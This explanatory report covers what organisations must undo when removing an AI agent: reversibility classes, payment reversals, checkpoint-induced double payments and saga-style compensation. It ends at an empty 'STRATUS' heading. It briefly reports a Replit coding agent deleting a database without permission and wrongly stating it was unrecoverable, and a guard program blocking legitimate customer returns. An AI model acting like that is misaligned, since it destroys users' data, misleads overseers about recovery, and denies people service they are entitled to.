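# Reversing the deployment of AI agents inside organisations

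## What an organisation has to undo when it removes an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools. It might open a mailbox, look up a vendor and write an entry in a ledger. A chatbot produces text that a person then acts on or ignores. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), agents differ because their calls to other software, file writes and code commits can change things in the world, sometimes in ways nobody intended. At DBS, a Singaporean bank, specialised agents already draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees.

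A deployment consists of an agent in regular use and its access rights, connections and assigned work. Some organisations end a deployment because a better agent comes along or the present one gives the sales team wrong answers, two reasons that IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* mentions. Others have to stop because a supplier withdraws the product or a government forbids it. Switching the agent off prevents further actions, but it does not reverse earlier ones or bring back the people who used to do the work.

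Estimates of how many firms run agents vary widely with the sample. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people online for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% reported scaling agents in at least one business function, against 22% at smaller organisations. The shares for single functions are much lower. Using the same survey, IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives 12% for IT, 9% for service operations and 5% for strategy and corporate finance. Official figures are lower still. *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that 16% used any AI and 7% of those used agents, or about 1% of all businesses. That fieldwork dates from early 2025, and most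 British businesses are small, so the two surveys may not conflict.

### How an agent connects to mail, finance and operations

Microsoft sells an agent for supplier invoices as part of Business Central, its business-management software. According to the *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent monitors an inbox for PDF invoices, extracts their data, matches each invoice to a vendor, suggests ledger accounts and drafts a purchase document for a person to review.

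The agent depends on several separate parts. A scheduled task watches the mailbox and forwards attachments to the agent. An administrator assigns the agent permissions and a role, which determine the parts of the software it can reach. The agent's built-in instructions are in its code, where Microsoft notes that users cannot see them. A firm also rearranges its mail around the agent if it follows Microsoft's advice to give the agent full ownership of the mailbox, so that staff don't accidentally read or remove messages, and not to let another agent share it.

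One agent can also leave three objects in Entra, Microsoft's company directory. The first is its account, called an agent identity, which has an identifier and, optionally, a sponsor, the person or group accountable for it. The second is the blueprint, through which the agent identity gets access tokens because it has no credentials of its own. The third is a user account belonging to that one agent identity, which Microsoft says an administrator can create for systems that accept only ordinary users.

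Outside the directory, an agent also has connectors, software that lets it reach other systems. Many follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and *How are AI agents used?* (2026) draws its evidence from 177,000 MCP tools. A connection to an outside data service may need an API key, a secret string that identifies the caller. Another may use an OAuth token, which lets one program act inside another with a user's permissions. IT Brew describes an agent that runs in Entra and works in Google Cloud, where a setting makes Google Cloud trust Entra's tokens. Somebody has to remove that setting separately.

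Many agents also have a memory, usually notes from earlier tasks that the software gives the model in later ones. An agent's configuration is everything that shapes its behaviour apart from the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. It consists of the memory, instructions, skills (stored procedures for particular jobs), tools, permissions, schedules and the choice of model.

### An invented invoice firm

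A hypothetical firm receives 4,000 supplier invoices a month, averaging $1,500 each. Its agent, which does more than Microsoft's product, reads the mailbox, posts the invoices to the ledger and then releases the payments, which total $6 million a month. Before the firm had the agent, clerks spent 15 minutes on each invoice, or 1,000 hours a month, which is the work of about six clerks. The firm now has two clerks left.

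Few real firms hand over as much as the invoice firm. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a press release about a survey of 1,754 senior leaders, reports that 21% of organisations let agents initiate financial transactions, though EY has an interest in the subject because it sells advice on AI controls. Cutting four clerks out of six is rarer still. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper on AI of every kind, found AI-related falls in employment at only 2% of firms, and 66% of the firms using AI relied on it solely to augment people's tasks. The invoice firm is therefore a hard case, but a firm can reach the same position without dismissing anybody, by moving clerks to other work and leaving vacancies unfilled.

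### Restoration, compensation and residue

Restoration returns a system to the state it was in before an action. Compensation is a second action that offsets the first without erasing it, such as a refund or a reversing ledger entry. Residue is whatever stays changed after an organisation has attempted either.

IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) recounts a case from July 2025, when a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a database without permission. Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for entrepreneurs, was using the agent at the time. Its output incorrectly stated that the data could not be recovered, but Replit restored it from checkpoints, which are saved copies of an earlier state.

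Exact restoration needs more than a saved copy. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions:

1. Somebody or something recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever wants to undo the action can write that state back without another person's intervention.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

At the invoice firm, a draft that the agent filled in wrongly can meet all three, provided the accounting software keeps earlier versions. A payment fails the third as soon as the money reaches the vendor. An email that discloses one vendor's prices to another also fails it, because a backup can restore the firm's copy of the mailbox but the recipient has still read the prices.

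Restoring a file can also erase other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested eight cases in which an agent edited a file and someone else then edited it too. They restored the whole file to its state before the agent's edit, and this erased the other person's work every time. The files were small and synthetic, and Waghmare and Sufi work at the company behind the classification software their paper evaluates, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

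Whether a completed payment is irreversible or can be compensated is open to dispute. *Task-State Governance* (2026) classes completed financial settlements as irreversible, along with the deletion of account archives, and reserves compensation for cases such as a message cancelling a mistaken notification. Yet a refund fits the ordinary definition of compensation well enough. Much depends on the vendor, which may be honest and solvent and return the money within a week, or may have gone out of business. Waghmare and Sufi take a middle position, that a refund function does not by itself show that all the consequences are bounded.

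Residue can be trivial. In one test, the researchers created a database table with automatic row numbers and then removed it, but the database kept an empty internal table it had made for the numbering. Accountants leave residue in a ledger on purpose. They reverse a wrong entry with a second one and keep the original, so an auditor can find both.

### The five things to undo

Removing the agent from the invoice firm can involve reversing five things: the actions it has already taken, its access and connections, the choice of model and supplier, the division of work between people and agent, and the changes the agent has made to its own configuration. The firm can reverse any one of these without reversing the other four.

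If an agent pays a $1,500 invoice twice, the vendor can refund the second payment and a clerk can post a reversing entry so that the books balance. But the agent still has the credentials it used to make the payment, and whatever caused it to miss the duplicate is still in place when the next duplicate arrives.

A firm might start by revoking the agent's access. In an EY survey, 65% of organisations said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. Doing so prevents further wrong payments but doesn't recover money already sent to a vendor. It may also leave some access open. An administrator who deletes the agent's directory account can easily forget to revoke its API key for an outside data service, and anyone who obtains that key can keep using it at the firm's expense.

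The firm probably rents the agent's model from a supplier and can replace it without removing the agent. The new model then uses the old mailbox, the old payment rights, the old memory and the old instructions, which somebody may have spent weeks adjusting until the previous model handled credit notes properly. A switching cost is what an organisation must spend or lose to move from one supplier, model or way of working to another. Here it would include rewriting and retesting the instructions, and paying for any months left on the old contract. Going back to clerks also has a switching cost. Deleting the agent does not by itself cancel the contract with the supplier.

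The organisation also has to take back the work the agent was doing. If the firm switches the agent off on the last day of the month, 4,000 invoices still arrive the next month. The firm's fallback, meaning how it does the work when the agent is unavailable, is two clerks. Working only on invoices at the old pace, they can process 1,333, a third of the total. The other 2,667, worth $4 million, have to wait, even if the firm has already settled every past error and revoked every credential.

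The clerks have about 333 hours between them, which allows five minutes for each of the 4,000 invoices, where they once took 15. At that pace they might pay every vendor, but they would skip most of the checking. The definition of dependence therefore has to mention quality. An organisation depends on an agent when it can no longer do the work to the required standard without it. Rehiring four clerks would end the dependence once they had learned the job, but it would have no effect on the stray API key or the duplicate payment.

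The changes an agent made to itself are the easiest to overlook. Suppose a clerk approved an invoice with no matching purchase order, and the agent saved a note to its memory that this vendor's invoices need no match. The note is a self-modification, a change the agent makes to its own configuration, and it is only one line of text. It remains if the firm goes back to the original model, because the memory is stored outside the model. The firm has to delete the note separately, and doing so does not reverse the payments already made because of it.

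*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's situation into an epistemic state (its context and accumulated information) and a world state (its changes to the outside environment). It treats the epistemic state as always reversible, by cutting the context back to an earlier point, and the world state as only partly reversible. That seems right for the text a model works from during a single task. But a stored note outlasts the task and later tasks act on it, so when planning a removal it is safer to count the note as part of the world state.

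The five reversals can also interfere with one another. Guy Bourgault of the technology-services company Concentrix told IT Brew that he advises clients to deactivate an agent without fully removing it, and to archive its prompts, knowledge articles and guardrails in case they need it back. In the same article, Will Pocknell, who directs cybersecurity at the integrator Insight, describes offboarding as cleaning up all of an agent's artefacts, almost as if it had never existed. Pocknell's approach leaves less for an attacker to find. But if the invoice firm follows it on the first day, the firm will also delete the note about purchase orders, which is the quickest explanation for a year of unmatched payments that nobody has looked for yet.

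## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

An organisation that wants to reverse an agent's past actions first has to know which of them it can reverse. Waghmare and Sufi propose settling this before the agent acts. In their scheme, Reversibility Classes, a program assigns each tool call that the agent proposes to one of five classes, and the class determines whether the agent may go ahead alone. The classes also help whoever later reviews the agent's log and decides what to do about each entry.

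### The five Reversibility Classes

| Class | Name | When it applies | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing in the outside environment | Act alone |
| R1 | Restorable | The actor can return the system to its exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an equivalent state that the actor accepts, at a limited and knowable cost | Ask first, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
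| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access, credentials and availability also belong here | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | The call discloses information, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

R1 requires three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the right to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. An audit log can supply the record without meeting the other two conditions. For example, it might contain a vendor's old bank details after the agent replaced them, but that doesn't give the agent the right to restore them.

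A call with more than one effect takes the highest class of any of them. A tool that the program doesn't recognise gets R4. The class applies only if the call works as requested, so it doesn't cover a tool that malfunctions and wipes a whole folder when the agent asked it to edit one file.

The inputs to a call can lower its class, but only if they match a narrowly defined safe form. The absence of dangerous words isn't enough, because a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data but can also run a function that changes it.

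An organisation can also move an action to a lower class by saving the earlier state before each call. The program must confirm that the save worked; otherwise the action keeps its original class. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that one reason to run critical tasks, such as updating a database, through ordinary scripts is that a script can write an "undo file" recording the original state or the exact inverse operation. Neither method helps with a payment or a disclosure.

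Notifications are a weak point in the scheme. Sending content to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. But if an agent moves a meeting and the calendar software emails the guests, Waghmare and Sufi rate only the calendar change. A reviewer who counted the emails would choose a higher class, and Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

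### How far to trust the ratings

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and published the result as a registry. It rates 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are R4. That figure depends on which tools they collected and how they judged them. It doesn't measure what agents do, because an agent may call a search tool a hundred times for every email it sends.

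MCP lets the maker of a tool attach hints, for example that the tool only reads, that it can destroy data or that it interacts with things outside a closed system. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes and could compare them with the registry's classes for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The hints were stricter for 85 of these and less strict for 33.

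Some of the differences are artefacts of the translation, because no combination of hints produces R2 and so all 13 comparable R2 tools differ automatically. Others would matter in use. For 20 tools, 14 of them rated R4 in the registry, an agent following the hints could proceed where it would have to ask under the registry's ratings. The MCP specification advises against trusting hints from an untrusted source. However, the comparison cannot show whether the hints or the registry are right about any particular tool, since the registry's ratings are drafts that its makers produced with AI assistance.

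Sufi, a co-author, also reviewed the ratings for 150 tools, so the review was not independent. Sufi left two unrated for lack of evidence. Of the other 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. An AI system had proposed 139 of the 148 ratings, and Sufi approved them in batches. At least one proposal was wrong. It put a browser search tool in R0 and missed an option that writes the output to a file.

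Sufi confirmed the registry's class for 28 of the 34 R0 tools in the sample and 30 of the 34 R4 tools, but for only one of the 31 R1 tools, moving 15 of the others to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The sample's match rate of 51% understates agreement across the whole registry because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool. Weighting each class by its size gives about 74%, but most of that agreement is on easy cases. The disagreement over R1 tools matters more to someone planning a reversal, who cares most about the tools marked as exactly restorable.

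The program also passed all 738 checks of its rules, but Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show that the program follows the rules, not that the rules are correct. Nobody outside the project has rated the tools, so it is unknown whether two organisations would classify them the same way. A firm can use the registry as a first draft but should check the R1 entries against its own systems before relying on them.

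### Scoring the way back

A class treats every compensable action alike, whether it costs a $5 fee or a $5,000 one. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 instead. A person first writes down, for every tool that changes something, how its effect could be undone. The program then searches these notes for a sequence of steps leading back from the proposed action and scores each step:

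- An exact inverse scores the author's confidence in the note, called its weight.
- An action that can be undone only under some condition scores the weight if the condition holds at that moment, and otherwise 0.
- A compensation scores the weight reduced by the share lost, so a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 10% give 0.855.
- An action that uses up something irreplaceable, or that has an effect outside the system such as an outgoing email, scores 0.

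The recovery sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If that score is below 0.80, or if the program finds no way to undo the action, POLAR refuses the action. Nobody runs the sequence to test it, so it is a hypothesis about recovery.

The 979 plans that POLAR approved had only four different scores: 1.000, 0.990, 0.855 and 0.810. Each score follows from weights that a person chose in advance. The cut-off is also a choice, and raising it to 0.90 would have rejected 316 of those plans, almost a third.

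Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. None of the six was among the strongest models of 2026. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business, most clearly for the weaker models at the airline, and fell or stayed level in the rest. At the shop, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there, which customers legitimately request.

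It is also doubtful that the search for a way to undo actions produced the gains. In one test the researchers told the program to accept only exact inverses. Their airline notes contain none, so it refused nearly every change, yet the score still rose by 0.087 over the unguarded agent, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Refusing more often may have been enough to raise the score. The scores measure whether the agent completed the task as the benchmark defines it, and nobody labelled the blocked actions as harmful or harmless.

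### The reversibility ratio

*Revisable by Design* sorts actions into four kinds. Idempotent actions, in its usage, change nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file. (Elsewhere the word also covers actions that do change something but have no further effect when repeated.) Reversible actions have an exact inverse, compensable ones have an acceptable remedy, and irreversible ones have none at a tolerable cost. From these it builds a ratio for a task $T$:

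$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{idempotent tools} + \text{reversible tools}}{\text{all tools available for } T}$$

Suppose the invoice firm's agent has eight tools. Three are read-only and cover the mailbox, the vendor list and the purchase orders. Two create and amend draft entries, and the agent can undo both. Posting an entry and emailing a vendor are compensable, and releasing a payment is irreversible. The ratio is 5/8, or 0.625.

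The ratio counts the tools an agent has, not the calls it makes or the money involved. If the firm adds two more lookup tools, the ratio rises to 7/10, or 0.70, although the agent still releases $6 million a month. If the firm instead removes the payment tool and has a clerk release the payments, the ratio becomes 5/7, or 0.71. The two figures are almost the same, but only the second change prevents the agent from paying the wrong vendor.

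*Revisable by Design* also uses the ratio to derive that at least (1 − ρ) × *n* calls in a run of *n* should on average be compensable or irreversible. For an invoice that takes eight calls (three lookups, a draft, two amendments, a posting and a payment), the minimum is three, but only two are compensable or irreversible. The derivation works if an agent uses all its tools about equally often, which real agents have no reason to do.

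The paper's tests only partly support the ratio. The tools were simulated, and the user changed the request partway through each test. A language model scored the outcome from 1 to 5. The researchers compared an agent that went back to the earliest conflicting action with one that had known about the change from the start. In the table of scores, the second agent was better by 0.19 points where the ratio was 1.0, by 0.77 at 0.75, by 0.68 at 0.5 and by 0.44 at 0.25. (The accompanying text gives 0.87 for the lowest ratio, which doesn't match the table.) The gap was larger when a task had any costly tools, but among those tasks a lower ratio did not mean a larger gap.

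The three schemes agree about many actions but disagree about email. *Revisable by Design* classifies a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi rate an email to an outsider R4, and POLAR scores it 0. The right rating depends on the email. A correction can fix an invitation that gave the wrong time, but it can't undo sending one vendor's prices to another. Since a program can't distinguish these cases from the action "send email" alone, the stricter rating is the better default for an agent that emails outsiders unsupervised.

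### Thirteen common actions and their time limits

The ratings below apply the definitions in Reversibility Classes to ordinary office actions. They do not come from the registry, and several of the actions could reasonably be put in a neighbouring class.

| Action | What undoing it takes | Time limit | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email in Gmail, undo period still running | Pressing Undo | 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, as the user chooses | R1 if the agent can press Undo |
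| Sending an email to an outside customer, undo period over | Sending a correction; the customer keeps the original | No way to withdraw it | R4 |
| Sending an email to colleagues on Exchange Online | Recalling it, which deletes their copies | 365 days by default | R2, or R4 if it disclosed something they should not have seen |
| Deleting an email | Restoring a retained copy | As long as the organisation keeps the copy | R1 if the agent can restore it, R3 if only an administrator can, R4 if no copy exists |
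| Drafting a journal entry | Deleting or correcting the draft | Until someone posts it | R1 |
| Posting a journal entry | Posting a reversing entry; both stay in the ledger | No fixed limit, but a late correction falls in a later accounting period | R2 |
| Paying by ACH, error found quickly | Sending a reversal for the full amount | Five banking days after settlement | R3 |
| Paying by ACH, error found later | Requesting a return, which the receiving bank may refuse | The receiving bank must answer within ten banking days | R3 if the payee cooperates, otherwise R4 |
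| Paying by wire through Fedwire | Asking the recipient to send the money back | Final once credited | R3 if the payee cooperates, otherwise R4 |
| Refunding a customer's card | Charging the customer again, with their agreement | Depends on the customer | R3 |
| Editing a shared file | Restoring the saved version | As long as the organisation keeps old versions | R1 if nobody else has since edited or relied on the file |
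| Deleting a database | Restoring a backup | As long as the organisation keeps the backup | R1 if the agent can restore it in full, R3 if an administrator must, R4 if no backup exists |
| Giving someone access to a system | Withdrawing the access | Before that person uses it | R3 |

The limit for deleted mail, files and databases is a local setting that somebody has to look up before relying on it. Providers and networks set the mail and payment limits in their own rules, which contain some exceptions.

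Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists the four undo periods, and University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* states that staff cannot recall a message once the period ends. The undo button is part of Gmail's screen, so an agent that sends mail through a software connection may not have one. In that case, its messages are R4 as soon as they are sent.

Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, allows far more. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* explains that the sender starts a recall in Outlook and a program then deletes the original from the recipients' mailboxes. By default, this works for messages up to 365 days old, according to Practical 365's *Follow Up Improvements for the “New” Message Recall*. It works even on messages that people have read, unless an administrator has turned that off, but not on mailboxes on a company's own servers.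 Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023) notes that the system keeps copies of recalled messages from mailboxes under a retention rule or a litigation hold, so that lawyers can still find them.

Until this year, an organisation could recall only emails sent to its own users. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* announced a feature that lets an administrator put trusted outside organisations on an allow list. Those organisations can then recall emails they sent to the administrator's users. The rollout is planned from mid-August to early September 2026. The feature is off by default, so the invoice firm could recall an email to a vendor only if that vendor's administrator had already put the firm on the allow list.

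### Getting a payment back

The Automated Clearing House (ACH) is the US network for routine bank transfers such as wages and supplier payments, and the association Nacha writes its rules. If a firm makes an ACH payment in error, its bank can send a reversal, which takes the money back out of the payee's account. Nacha requires the reversal to be available to the payee's bank within five banking days after the wrong payment settled. Grasshopper Bank's *ACH Reversals* gives customers the same deadline and advises them to start as soon as possible.

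A reversal sent on time may still not recover the money. Stockman Bank's *Reversals* says that the receiving bank need not post a reversal that would overdraw the payee's account, or one against a closed account. The Clearing House (2021), a payments company owned by large banks, answered a question about a business that had paid twice by mistake and whose reversal of one payment was returned for insufficient funds. The business could try again, but only within the original five days, and it had to make a reasonable attempt to notify the payee.

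Whether a payment can be reversed also depends on the reason for the error. Stockman Bank accepts reversals for a wrong amount, a wrong account number, a duplicate or a wrong date. If an agent paid a fraudulent invoice in full, on time and to the account printed on it, the payment would not qualify. The bank also requires the reversal within 24 hours of discovering the error. A rules summary from the payments association Macha applies the 24-hour limit to whole files of payments but not to single entries, though customers must follow their own bank's rule if it is tighter.

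After five days, the firm's bank can only ask the receiving bank to return the payment. It can ask for any reason, and according to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*, the receiving bank must answer within ten banking days but may refuse. Wires are harder to undo from the start. The Federal Reserve's *Fedwire® Funds Service* advertises that payments are final once they reach the receiving bank's account at the Federal Reserve, which is a drawback for a firm whose agent has sent money to the wrong place, though it benefits the recipient.

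### Who acts, when, and who has already seen the result

A tool's name is therefore a poor guide to its class. Even closing a browser tab is hard to classify. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a plain form, closed the tab without saving and reopened it. The text came back in their Chromium and Firefox set-ups but not in Safari. The registry rates the action R3, but Sufi's review rated it R4.

Whether an action can be undone can depend more on when someone checks it than on the action itself. Suppose the invoice firm's agent pays by ACH and a clerk looks for duplicates once a month, on the last banking day. A month has about 21 banking days, so only payments from roughly the last quarter of the month are still within the five-day limit. A daily check would let the clerk review nearly all payments within that limit, without any change to the agent or its tools.

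An action's class depends on who has seen its result, even when the technical undo is perfect. An administrator can withdraw mistaken access to the payroll folder in a few seconds, but if the wrong person has already opened it, withdrawing access doesn't undo the disclosure. "Outsider" therefore has to include some people inside the company, and for payroll data it includes most of the staff.

The access rights of whoever undoes an action matter most when a firm removes the agent. While the agent is running, an edit may count as R1 because the agent's own account can access the saved version and restore it. Once an administrator revokes that account, the same edit is R3 until someone else has both the saved copy and the right to restore it. An R1 rating in the agent's log may therefore depend on an account that no longer exists. Whoever plans the removal should transfer the saved copies and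 restore rights to a person before switching off the account.

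## Recovering from actions an agent has already taken

Recovering from an agent's mistakes takes five steps, usually in this order:

1. Stop the agent from taking further actions.
2. Establish from logs what it did.
3. Restore whatever allows exact restoration.
4. Compensate for the rest.
5. Record the residue.

The firm should stop the agent first, because an agent that is still running can repeat a mistake while somebody repairs the first one. It should then restore backups before making compensating changes, because restoring a backup removes everything written since, including corrections. A clerk who posts reversing entries in the morning and restores last night's ledger in the afternoon has to post the entries again. Deadlines justify exceptions to this order, so if a bank reversal is about to expire, the firm should send it even if nobody has finished reading the logs.

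Suppose that on a Monday the invoice firm's agent releases 30 payments of $1,500 each, 20 by ACH and 10 by wire, emails the 30 suppliers to say so, and then crashes. The software restarts it from its last checkpoint, which was saved before the payments. The agent pays and emails all 30 suppliers again, so the firm has overpaid by $45,000. A clerk notices on Wednesday.

### Why restarting from a checkpoint can repeat a payment

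Stopping the agent means suspending its scheduled task and its right to release payments, and switching off automatic restarts. Many agent frameworks, the software that runs an agent's steps and calls its tools, can return an agent to a checkpoint after a crash. The checkpoint holds the agent's own state, such as the conversation so far. Restoring it does not reverse a payment at the bank, so an agent returned to a point just before a payment will send the money again.

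Each request to a payment service carries a reference number, and if the same number arrives twice, the service treats the second request as a retry and doesn't pay again. This works for an ordinary program that repeats its request exactly, but a language model writes the request from scratch each time and may use a new number. Even at the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable, small rounding differences in the processors can change the text.

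*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether restoring an agent to a checkpoint could make it repeat a payment. The test used the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank that checked reference numbers. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The checkpoint was just before the payment, which is the worst case, so the test shows that a restore can cause a double payment but not how often this happens in ordinary use. The paper also surveyed 12 frameworks and found user reports of similar faults, including complaints that CrewAI had sent emails again and that retries in n8n had charged customers repeatedly. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

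Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a single-use approval that the agent has already used. In the same simulated set-up, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it a second time in both trials, but a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected it.

The remedy in each case is a record that the checkpoint can't roll back. Zheng and colleagues propose a program between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible call. If a restored agent repeats a call, the program returns the recorded reply instead of making the call again. If the amount or recipient has changed, it blocks the call. The program relies on a second language model to compare the calls, and they have not tested it. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a related tool, Crab, which gives a restored agent stored responses so that it doesn't repeat completed actions. More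 simply, the invoice firm's payment software could refuse a second payment with the same supplier and invoice number, whatever reference the agent attaches.

### Establishing what the agent did

The clerk can start with the agent's log of tool calls, but a crash may have cut it short, so the clerk also needs the bank statement, the ledger and the mail server's record of sent messages. The duplicate payments look ordinary in the bank's records because their reference numbers differ. The clerk can find them only by matching payments on supplier, amount and invoice number.

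The agent's own account of events is weaker evidence than any of these. The Replit agent's output wrongly ruled out recovering Lemkin's database, and anyone who accepted that would have had no reason to look for the checkpoints that restored it. A model can also misstate what has already happened while it plans a repair. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) reports a test in which DeepSeek R1 had to plan how to get friends to a wedding. After a traffic alert at 1:00, its new schedule had a driver set out for the airport at 1:05, although he had arrived there at 12:40 under the original schedule.

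The clerk's finished list should have one row for each action, giving the time, the system, the value before and after, and anyone outside the firm who has seen the result.

### Restoring files, code and database tables

Restoring a saved copy is the obvious way to undo an agent's changes, but it can also erase other people's work. For example, if the agent rewrites the second paragraph of the firm's payment policy at ten o'clock and a colleague adds a fifth paragraph at eleven, restoring the copy from before ten removes both changes.

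Waghmare and Sufi compared this whole-file method with two more careful ones. The second restores the file only if nobody has edited it since the agent did. The third is a three-way merge, in which a program compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. They tested all three methods on four versions of a text file in four situations, for 48 observations in total. The table shows three of the situations, and all four files gave the same result in each.

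| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | No change; a person must decide | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | No change; a person must decide | No change; a person must decide |

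In the fourth situation, which accounts for the remaining 12 observations, no saved copy was available and the program withheld the agent's edit.

The same problem is less visible with code. Developers commonly keep code in Git, which stores each saved version as a commit. The registry rates the tool that makes a commit as exactly restorable, because a command can step back by one version. In the tests, this worked when the agent's commit was the latest. When a contributor had made another commit afterwards, the command removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file survived on disk. When the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the command restored the files but not the markers that record an unfinished merge.

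In the most instructive case, an agent created a table in SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs, and somebody else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its state before the agent acted, but it also deleted the row. The recovery would have passed a test that only compared the database with its earlier state. Whoever restores something therefore needs to check both that the agent's change is gone and that later work is still there.

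Undoing a change to a value in a table needs a different method. SQLite's rollback command cancels only unfinished changes, and the agent's tool had finished its change before it returned. Saving the old value worked, provided it was written back only if the current value was still the one the agent had written. For example, if the agent had replaced a supplier's bank account A with account B, A would be restored only if the record still showed B. Later changes to the same row therefore survived, as did changes to other rows.

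The Git and SQLite tests covered 16 situations with two sets of text each, and a full repeat gave identical results. Waghmare and Sufi chose the situations to test particular claims about recovery, so the results don't estimate how often restoration fails. They made the later edits one at a time, so the tests didn't cover someone saving a file during restoration, which could happen on a busy shared drive.

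### Sagas

A firm cannot undo many actions by restoring an earlier state, and a mistake often involves several such actions. Database researchers faced this problem long before AI agents. A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all, and the database often locks the records involved until the transaction finishes. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) write in *SAGAS* that long transactions hold resources so long that they delay the shorter, more common ones. They proposed splitting a long job into a sequence of small transactions, called a saga. Either every transaction succeeds or the system runs compensating transactions to make up for the part already done.

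Chang and Geng illustrate the pattern with a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. It takes five bookings, each with its own cancellation:

1. The flight to Berlin
2. The Berlin hotel
3. The train to Cologne
4. The Cologne hotel
5. The flight home

Suppose the Cologne hotel turns out to be full. The fourth booking failed, so there is nothing to cancel there. The system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. With $T$ for a booking and $C$ for its cancellation, the sequence is

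$$T_1,\; T_2,\; T_3,\; C_3,\; C_2,\; C_1$$

The cancellations run backwards because later steps can depend on earlier ones, as the hotel dates depend on the flight.

A saga gives up two things that an ordinary transaction provides. First, other people can see and act on the intermediate results, so another traveller may have found the flight full while the system was holding a seat it later cancelled. Second, the end state differs from the starting state, since the airline may keep a fee. A cancellation can also fail, and then a person has to take over. It therefore makes sense to put the steps that are hardest to compensate last. The invoice firm's agent should match and post an invoice before paying it, and should email the supplier only after the payment has gone through.

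It also matters which actions belong to the same saga. *Revisable by Design* tested a rule for when a user changes a request partway through a job. The agent undoes the earliest action that conflicts with the change and everything after it. In the main experiment of 1,008 runs, this matched the quality of starting again from scratch and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. The rule suits a single job in which later steps depend on earlier ones. But if the invoice firm's agent also correctly paid 200 other invoices on Tuesday, the rule would reverse those payments too. Each invoice is its own saga, so the clerk should undo only the 30 duplicates.

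The published procedure also works through the actions from earliest to latest, the opposite of a saga. When actions depend on each other, the saga's order is safer. For instance, an accounting program might not let anyone delete a supplier's record while a later purchase order still refers to it.

### SagaLLM

SagaLLM applies the pattern to groups of language-model agents. For each operation, it records the inputs, the outputs, the model's stated reasoning and the compensating operation. It also keeps a graph of the dependencies between operations, which the software uses to work out what to compensate for, and in what order, if one fails. Separate agents, each given only a short text, check plans against the constraints. SagaLLM keeps these records and checks outside the planning model because models lose track of earlier facts in long conversations.

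The tests, from March 2025, compared SagaLLM with Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 working alone on four planning problems. In one problem, a family has to cook and collect relatives from the airport before a 6:00 dinner, but then one flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's revised plan broke three constraints stated in the problem by leaving the oven unattended, allowing 30 minutes for an hour's drive and moving dinner to 6:30.

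Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM dealt correctly with the wedding traffic alert. Their own table weakens this claim, because o1's plan gets everyone to the venue by 2:40 for photographs at 3:00, and they describe that plan as feasible, if coarse. They give no success rates, so a reader can't tell how reliably SagaLLM does better. The tests also involved only schedules, with no bookings sent to airlines or hotels, so they provide little evidence about whether compensation works when an outside company has to agree to it.

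Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's list of compensating actions in their customer-service simulations. Average task scores rose in seven of 18 combinations of model and business, compared with the same agent unguarded, and fell in the other eleven. Four of the gains were at the airline, while at the shop gpt-oss-120B's score fell about as far as it had under POLAR. The simplified version is not a validated copy of SagaLLM, but the results give no reason to expect a list of compensating actions to improve an agent's work generally.

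### STRATUS

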